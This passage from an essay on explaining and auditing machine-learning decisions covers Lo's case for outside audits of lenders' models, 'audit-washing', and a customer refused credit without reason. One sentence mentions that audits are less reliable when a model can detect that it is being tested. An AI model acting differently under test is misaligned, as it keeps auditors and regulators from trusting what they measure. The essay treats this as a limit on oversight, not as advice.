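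But the stocking shoppers denied that position had influenced them even when asked directly, so questioning people can produce another plausible story. A network is easier to examine in this respect, because a lender can run its model a thousand times with one figure changed, while a loan officer who has already read an application can't forget it and start again.

Zerilli and colleagues have a strong case against demanding a complete account of a network's calculation, since no person could give one for their own decisions, but a weaker case against an applicant who asks to see her data, to know what would have changed the result, and to have someone review it. Courts and banks also keep records and allow appeals for human decisions, partly because officials can be wrong about their own reasons. The opacity of human judgment is a reason to want such checks on both human and network decisions.

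### Letting outsiders examine the model

An applicant usually can't check whether a lender's claim about what would have changed its decision is true, so someone else has to. Lo argued in 2022 that outsiders' inability to understand a company's models is a reason to give them access, though companies might raise it as an objection.

Lo argues that insiders have no distinct advantage over outsiders in understanding a machine learning model if both have equal access to it. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software themselves, so even if they lose track of some details, they understand its logic much better than an outsider who opens the code for the first time. In machine learning, training sets the weights, and neither outsiders nor the engineers who ran the training can read them.

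The parts that people can read are relatively simple. Training code is often short because it uses standard software libraries, and companies usually keep it separate from the software that serves their customers. An auditor can therefore study how a company collected and cleaned its data, how it designed the training, and what the model predicts, without reading the company's other code. Lo thinks companies would also find it harder to refuse an audit on grounds of trade secrecy, because the model's complexity doesn't lie in code they invented. Governments could require such audits much as they require financial ones.

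The argument fits a credit model well, but it depends heavily on "equal access". A lender may guard its customer records more closely than its code, and the auditor needs the records most. With large language models, insiders can also trace circuits and run experiments on weights that outsiders never see. Much of what people know about how Haiku works comes from the company that built it.

Insiders' advantage seems to come mostly from access, though, which supports Lo's conclusion. Once Meta published Llama's weights, Arora and colleagues could trace the Dallas question through its neurons without working at Meta. If access is the main difference, a regulator can reduce insiders' advantage by requiring companies to share it.

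Lo goes further and thinks it isn't worth looking for human-interpretable causes inside opaque models. That conclusion doesn't follow from the case for audits. An auditor who compares results across groups may find that a model rejects too many applicants from one district, but to fix the problem, the lender still has to find out what the model bases those rejections on. Good audit results are also less reliable when a model can detect that it is being tested.

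Some audits are also too weak to provide much evidence. Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by 'audit-washing' practices* covers a report that found many technology industry audits give false assurance. In these audits, companies either assess themselves or have outsiders judge them against the companies' own goals. According to the same report, a well-designed audit can substitute for an explanation, because the auditors investigate the system themselves rather than relying on what its developers choose to disclose.

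A phone company turned CK down for bad credit, but the explanation she later received showed her credit standing as very good. She had no way to find out what caused the difference. An auditor with her data and access to the scoring program could have rerun the calculation and compared the two results, whether the program was a table of points or a deep network.
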